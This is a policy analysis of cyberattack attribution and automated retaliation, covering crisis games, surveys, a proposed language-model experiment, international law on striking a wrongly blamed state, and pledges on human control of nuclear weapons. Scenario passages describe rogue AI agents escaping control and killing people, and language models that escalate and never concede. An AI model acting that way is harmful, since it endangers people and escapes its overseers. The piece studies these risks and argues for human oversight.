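In the Iran game, the players immediately called for military strikes. In the other two, uncertainty held them back, and one complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against". But the Iran game also had the most deaths and the weakest opponent, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference came from confidence. Harding acknowledges this and wants to run more games that vary one factor at a time.

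In the China game, as in Solar Sunrise, the attack came during a wider crisis. China was moving against Taiwan, and this seemed to reduce the players' doubts about who had poisoned the water, even though confidence in the attribution was low. Most players in all three games also said the attacker's intent didn't matter, which would be a dangerous rule if the attacker turned out to be software that had escaped its owner's control.

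Some players in the Russia game feared that waiting for a firm attribution would encourage Moscow. However, one cyber expert told the group that the United States had no counterattack ready and would need weeks to prepare one. Investigators could have used those weeks to work on the attribution without delaying the cyber response.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis game that was run four times. About 50 people took part, two thirds of them analysts and the rest current or former officials. In the game's scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players had to advise the president. They were given no culprit until a week later in the game, when they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

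The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would have liked China to join an international coalition. If it was rogue AI, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China in the first week would have had great difficulty getting that help a week later.

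These players were inclined toward more aggressive measures because they did not know whether more attacks were coming. They also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, and chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots. Software could begin some of this work without an attribution.

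Surveys can isolate the effect of confidence in an attribution better than these games, because researchers can vary it at random. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose between pairs of scenarios. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a pair in which the attack might be attributed to China with 70 per cent certainty in one scenario and to the United Kingdom with 40 per cent certainty in the other. The scenarios also varied the means of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

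Lower certainty reduced support for retaliation, but the effect depended on the suspect. Respondents gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals. An intelligence agency that reports 70 per cent certainty should already have counted rivalry as a reason for suspicion, so people who then add their own suspicion are counting the same evidence twice. Software could make the same mistake if one program used the political situation to name a culprit and a second program used it again to increase suspicion of that country when choosing the response.

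In a survey of the public reported in *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the type of attack, the damage, and the certainty and timing of the attribution. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and the certainty and timing of the attribution had the largest effect. This result makes it more plausible that confidence mattered in the CSIS games, although survey respondents risk nothing by choosing retaliation.

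### The missing experiment with language models

The same method would work with language models, and it would be cheap. Researchers could write 20 incidents like the one in the strait, each in 24 versions that combine four levels of confidence about who was responsible (50, 70, 93 and 99 per cent), three suspects (a rival, an ally and an unnamed state) and two deadlines (five minutes and a week). Running each version five times would give 2,400 answers per model. Eight models would give 19,200, about a twentieth of the number that Jensen and colleagues collected.

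The list of actions should include gathering more evidence and asking the suspect for an explanation, as well as blocking, disabling a machine and launching a strike. The main result would be how often each model attacked the suspect at each level of confidence. If a model struck in 5 per cent of runs at 50 per cent confidence and in 80 per cent of runs at 99 per cent, it would at least be responding to the evidence. If it struck about half the time at every level, better attribution software would hardly improve its decisions. Comparing the results for different suspects would show whether the model counted rivalry twice.

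Officers should answer the same questions so that the model's error rate can be compared with a human one. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run as a randomised trial, in which players with at least ten years' experience in national security received different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. Researchers could vary how confident the attribution is in the same way. An AI agent could also play the attacker and try to frame another country. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which an agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past Chinese cyber operations played China against members of Congress.

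In a second round, researchers should tell some of the models that they have struck the wrong country. To prevent a war, the attacker would probably have to stop, admit the mistake and offer compensation. Payne's models never chose even the smallest concession in any of the 21 games, though none of them had to decide what to do after striking an innocent country.

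## Legal limits and state pledges on automated retaliation

A state that retaliates against the wrong country has usually broken international law, even if its officials acted in good faith. Lawyers disagree about the exceptions, and an honest mistake may be easier to excuse after a military strike than after a milder cyber operation. States have also promised to keep humans in control of some weapons. Most of these promises concern the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and hardly any cover the earlier judgment about who attacked.

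### An innocent state

Suppose malware stops every crane at state A's largest port. A's software attributes the attack to state B and, within a minute, disables the computers that run B's largest port. In a worse version, the malware blows up a power station in A and kills 30 people, and A's software destroys a power station in B. B is innocent in both cases. A criminal gang attacked the port and a third state attacked the power station, each through hijacked computers in B.

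A is free to automate the defence of its own network. Haataja (2024) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that blocking hostile traffic is lawful because it has no effects in another state. Disabling B's port would have effects there, and states disagree about what a cyber operation must do to violate another country's sovereignty. France and Iran seem to object to any unauthorised entry into their systems, while New Zealand does not. In 2018 Britain denied that sovereignty was a separate rule in cyberspace, so it would ask only whether A had used force or tried to coerce B. Almost everyone would consider destroying the power station a use of force.

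A state can't escape responsibility by pointing out that no human chose the target. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, Schmitt (2020) argues that this is because humans program autonomous systems and decide to use them. Unintended damage can also count as a use of force. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges, also spread to computers in other countries without harming them. Haataja writes that if it had caused similar damage there, that would have been a use of force against those countries.

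A therefore needs a legal justification for what its software did. The most relevant justifications are countermeasures for the port and self-defence for the power station.

### The countermeasure

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop a wrongful act or repair the harm. It may not be a punishment, so a system designed purely to retaliate cannot produce lawful countermeasures, even when it identifies the right state. If state A mistakes state B for its attacker, it cannot justify disabling B's port as a way to make B stop, because B isn't attacking.

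The harm to B must also be commensurate with the harm to A. The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, so switching off B's port computers is easier to justify than wiping them.

Before taking a countermeasure, A must normally call on B to stop, notify B of the planned measure and offer to negotiate. Software could send all three messages in a fraction of a second, but nobody in B could read them in time. Schmitt notes that an absolute duty to give notice would rule out automatic responses. States that have taken a position reject a duty to give notice when it would help the other side prepare or would reveal a secret capability. Stroppa takes a stricter view in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*. She thinks that even in an urgent case the victim must call on the other state to stop, although some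 scholars doubt this. The call would have been useful here, because B's officials could have denied the attack and perhaps found the hijacked computers.

### Self-defence

A state may use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack", which the International Court of Justice described in 1986 as the gravest form of the use of force. Whether an attack qualifies depends on its scale and effects. An explosion that kills 30 people would very probably qualify. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding guide by a group of international lawyers, spying and brief interruptions of inessential services would not.

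Cases in between are harder to classify. The United States holds that any illegal use of force may justify self-defence, while most states set a higher threshold. France would treat a cyberattack as an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage or paralysed large parts of the country. Stroppa writes that no state or international organisation has ever publicly classified a cyber operation as an armed attack, not even Stuxnet. That leaves no officially recognised examples for training software.

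Even after an armed attack, force must be necessary, meaning that peaceful measures have failed or would fail. It must also be proportionate to the aim of ending the attack, whereas the proportionality test for countermeasures compares the harm to each side. The victim must use force during the attack or soon afterwards. If the malware has finished its work and no further attack is coming, destroying B's power station would be unlawful retaliation even if B were guilty, because it would not defend anyone.

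Under the timing rule, the *Tallinn Manual* allows a reasonable period to respond, which depends on the circumstances and on how well prepared the victim is. A doesn't have to respond within minutes, so it can investigate for longer than its software does, but it can't wait indefinitely after the danger has passed.

### Linking the attack to B

The hijacked computers in B do not make B responsible. A countermeasure requires a wrongful act by a state, so A would have to show that B's own officials attacked the port or that the gang acted on B's instructions or under its direction or control. Schmitt mentions a possible exception if B failed in its duty to stop harmful activity on its territory. But A would have to show that failure too, and B may not have known about the hijacked computers.

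The rules on self-defence are less settled. The International Court of Justice has treated self-defence as a response to attacks by states or on their behalf. Some lawyers, and governments including those of the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, accept that it can also apply to attacks by groups acting alone. Many of them would allow force inside a country whose government is unable or unwilling to stop such a group. Under that view, A would have to ask B to act, or have good reason to think that asking was pointless, before concluding that B was unable or unwilling.

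Deeks and colleagues describe a case that none of these rules settles. Computers in one country cause explosions and deaths in another, but nobody can tell who controls the software. The country hosting the servers denies responsibility and refuses to shut them down. The victim might claim a right to fire a missile at the server farm without knowing who attacked it. Deeks and colleagues leave open whether it would have that right. They suggest that a victim that cannot identify the culprit may be able to halt an attack but not take further measures.

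International law sets no percentage for how sure A must be, so if A's software reported 93 per cent, A's lawyers would have no agreed figure to compare it with. The Netherlands says the burden of proof for self-defence is heavy. France, Britain and the United States say they have no duty to publish the evidence behind an attribution. Schmitt thinks a state that uses software to decide on a countermeasure needs relatively high certainty about who was responsible.

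### Does an honest mistake excuse A?

If A's software had a good record, A's officials had tested it carefully, and the false evidence would have fooled most analysts, then A's belief that B was guilty was wrong but reasonable.

This probably doesn't help A in the case of the port. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules on state responsibility, wrote that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed, partly because they did not want countermeasures to multiply. Some argued instead that states must be able to defend themselves against lesser attacks too, and that an honest and reasonable mistake should excuse them.

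A has a better argument in the case of the power station. The *Tallinn Manual* concludes that a reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence would excuse the use of force, because states need wide discretion when failing to respond could be disastrous. Some state practice supports this, but the International Court of Justice seemed to take the opposite view in 2003, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms.

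If the experts are right, A might have to compensate B for a few idle cranes but not for a ruined power station. This distinction makes sense for A, because waiting is more dangerous after a grave attack, but it makes very little sense for B, which has done nothing and has lost a power station and perhaps some of its people. B might even be unable to respond lawfully, because a state normally has no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. Its government would be unlikely to accept this while its cities had no power.

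Schmitt favors the view that a mistake of fact excuses a violation only when the rule requires intent, which the rule on sovereignty does not. Otherwise the innocent state would have no right to reparation, since a state owes reparation only for a wrongful act. He adds that the less control a state has over an operation, the more logical it is for it to bear the risk. If A's software carried out 100 countermeasures and identified the culprit correctly in 93 of them, A would owe reparation for the other seven. That would give A a reason to improve the software or use it less.

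Deeks and colleagues put more weight on how careful the state was. They would expect testing, impact assessments before deployment and continued oversight. Because this duty concerns the process and not the outcome, they accept that an algorithm, like a person, may sometimes be wrong without making the state legally responsible. That standard is sensible for judging officials, but it is worse than Schmitt's for deciding who bears the loss, because B had no say in how carefully A tested its software.

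By contrast, Schmitt says a mistake about the law clearly would not excuse A, for example if its software correctly reported that the cranes had stopped but wrongly classified this as an armed attack. States disagree about what counts as an armed attack, so A's programmers would be taking a legal risk whichever definition they chose.

### Responses that need no culprit

A has two other options that don't require it to identify a state. One is the plea of necessity, which lets a state breach an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. A could rely on it to disable a hijacked server in B during an attack, even though B is innocent, as long as this did not seriously impair B's essential interests. Disabling B's port would very likely fail that test.

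The plea of necessity suits a law like Japan's, which lets police disable a machine without naming the attacker. But Stroppa doubts that software can determine whether an essential interest is in danger, or whether the response would harm an essential interest of another state. France also regards invoking necessity as a political decision to be made case by case.

The other option is an unfriendly but lawful act, called a retorsion. A could slow hostile traffic on its own network, cut off communications from B or send a warning to the people who seem to be behind the attack. Stroppa thinks that software could take these steps without human intervention, provided they clearly do not risk a violation. She suggests that it might even enter the adversary's network and then leave the next step to people. This is legally riskier than the other examples, because the entry itself may be unlawful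 in the French and Iranian view.

| A's response | Must A identify the responsible state? | Does a reasonable mistake about B excuse A? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | No | A needs no excuse |
| Plea of necessity | No | B's innocence does not defeat the plea, but serious harm to B's essential interests does |
| Countermeasure | Yes | Probably not |
| Self-defence | Yes, or a non-state group on some views | Disputed |

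### What programmers can write down in advance

Software can already handle much of the technical work of a counterattack. In 2016 a program called Mayhem won a DARPA contest by finding and repairing flaws in its own software and exploiting flaws in its rivals', with no human help once the contest began. But the organisers had specified its rivals, and attacking them was the point of the contest. Haataja imagines a similar program, called Chaos, defending a real government. Chaos would have to work out who was attacking and which legal rules applied, using political as well as technical information.

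Programmers can write prohibitions into software more easily than permissions. They can forbid it to affect hospitals, make every measure expire after an hour, and end a measure when the hostile traffic stops. Deeks and colleagues suggest giving priority to reliable intelligence sources and setting acceptable error rates in advance. They also want any automatic cyber response to have the smallest effect that will halt the attack until a human can examine the situation. Such rules can keep the software within limits, but they can't establish that a particular response is lawful.

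Permissions depend more on context. Stroppa argues that the scale and effects of an attack are qualitative and cannot be encoded in a program. This is too strong if it means that numbers are useless, since a rule forbidding force unless an attack had killed someone would exclude many cases. But a death isn't enough to justify force, because the attack may be over, B's government may be willing to help, or the death may have been an accident.

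The two kinds of judgment divide roughly like this:

| Easier to write as a rule | Dependent on the case |
|---|---|
| Which types of target the software may never touch | Whether the attack is grave enough to be an armed attack |
| How long a measure lasts and when it stops | Whether a peaceful measure would work |
| Which actions require an official's approval | Whether the response is proportionate |
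| Which evidence is missing | Whether the evidence links a state to the attacker |
| Whether a call to stop has gone out | Whether the case is too urgent to wait for an answer |

Stroppa's argument fits programs built from fixed instructions better than current language models, which can read a legal manual and apply it to an unfamiliar case. But their legal opinions may be unreliable. On the crisis questions that Jensen and colleagues put to eight models, all five runs agreed less than half the time. A government's reading of the law also changes with its leaders, as Deeks and colleagues point out, so officials would have to keep revising the software.

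### Could AI make the judgment better?

Deeks and colleagues make a serious case for using AI to assess necessity and proportionality. It could compare far more options than a few tired officials could, and estimate the likely results of each. It might find a peaceful response that nobody had considered, or recommend hitting one command centre instead of several missile sites. Health officials routinely weigh the harm of false positives against that of false negatives, and Deeks and colleagues doubt that leaders do this as carefully before using force. Software could force leaders to consider the consequences of a mistaken strike.

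An automated system might also give a better explanation than a minister who relies on instinct, provided it lists its evidence instead of giving only a percentage.

The objections mostly concern data and how judgments build on one another. Software has few past attacks to learn from, and it may misread a government's intentions. Deeks and colleagues cite Iraqi troop movements towards Kuwait in the 1990s as an example of posturing that software could mistake for preparations to attack. They also warn that a small bias in one program's recommendation can distort the next program's, and so on.

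Suppose one program identifies the culprit correctly 93 per cent of the time. Three others assess whether there was an armed attack, whether force is necessary and how much is proportionate, and each is right 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all four answers will be right only about 80 per cent of the time. If the later programs rely on the first one's answer, checking their work will not reveal a mistake about which country was responsible.

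These objections apply less to software that only advises officials than to software that makes the decision itself. Software that recommends diplomacy can be useful even if it is often wrong, because officials can ignore it. Deeks and colleagues expect proportionality software to improve and say that an effective solution may be only a matter of time. But even with better estimates of harm, A would still attack the wrong state if the attribution was false.

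### May a president leave the decision to a machine?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. The Supreme Court held in 1863 that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress. An automatic response would have to fall within the president's power to resist an attack or be authorised by Congress.

Ashley Deeks and her co-authors wrote in 2018 that a world in which a computer makes the final decision to go to war was "hard to imagine". They thought a government might still need to let software act during a very fast cyberattack or after the loss of the country's leaders. They wanted political and military leaders to consider any counter-offensive that went beyond halting a cyberattack. They also warned that such systems could weaken parliaments that have a constitutional role in decisions about war.

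If a president switches on the software and it later attributes an attack to B, he has never decided that B attacked, and Congress has never considered a war with B. He might argue that he has delegated nothing because switching on the software is itself a decision, and that the software resembles a minefield, which also kills without a fresh order. The comparison is weak because a minefield does not determine which country to fight.

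A federal statute lets the president delegate functions that the law gives him to agency heads and to officials confirmed by the Senate, so it doesn't cover software if automating retaliation counts as delegation. The statute leaves intact any power to delegate that he has without it, though, and presidents have long given commanders advance authority to respond to attacks. But Congress can question a commander afterwards, which it can't do with software.

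Misidentification could also bypass limits set by Congress. The 2018 defence law names four states, including Iran. If software wrongly blamed Iran for an attack from elsewhere, a response would appear to be authorised even though the law's condition had not been met. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, but an automated exchange could be over long before the report arrived.

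### The Pentagon's directive and the cyber exception

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human to approve each shot, and it has no separate standard for attribution.

The directive also excludes cyber operations. Deeks and colleagues observed that the exclusion in the 2012 edition left the American military freer to develop cyber weapons that respond automatically. Haataja, writing after the 2023 revision, still describes the exclusion as American policy. He adds that states generally have no public policies on autonomous cyber systems, and that an American commission on AI recommended writing such a policy. The directive would therefore cover a drone that fired at a ship but might not cover software that disabled B's port.

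Tan thinks the directive's definitions should be updated but not overhauled. It is unclear whether the revision that the White House ordered in June 2026 will keep the cyber exception. According to NDTV, the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

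### Pledges on nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest nuclear pledge in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" seems to extend the pledge to early warning, and perhaps to attribution. However, "involvement" could mean anything from an independent check of the evidence to an officer watching a screen.

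The United States proposed similar wording in February 2023, in a declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to join. The version those countries endorsed that November left the wording out.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower pledge, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could honour this even if their leaders relied on software alone to identify an attacker. The pledge was still significant because China had not joined the earlier one. Russia joined neither. Both pledges are political promises, not treaties, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound by them.

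Congress put part of the principle into law in the defence act for 2025. The act makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The provision also mentions checking that orders are genuine, but not checking who attacked. As a statement of policy, it sets no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal spending on autonomous systems that select nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

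The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems and for nuclear-armed states to affirm that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. Its scope could include warning systems, but it sets no rule for attribution. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it is a recommendation.

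| Commitment | Does it cover warning or attribution? | Does it cover launch? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | No separate rule for attribution; excludes cyber systems | Human judgment over the use of force, but not approval of each shot | Binding inside the Pentagon; revision ordered in 2026 |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Warning, probably; attribution, arguably | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
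| United States and China, 2024 | No | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
| American defence act for 2025 | Authenticity of orders only | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Statutory policy without a penalty |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Perhaps warning; no rule for attribution | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Recommendation |

Lowther and McGiffin's proposed American dead hand would conflict with all four nuclear commitments in automatic mode. In manual mode the president would still decide, which would satisfy the pledge with China and probably the American statute. Whether it satisfied the 2022 pledge would depend on what the officers between the sensors and the president could check.
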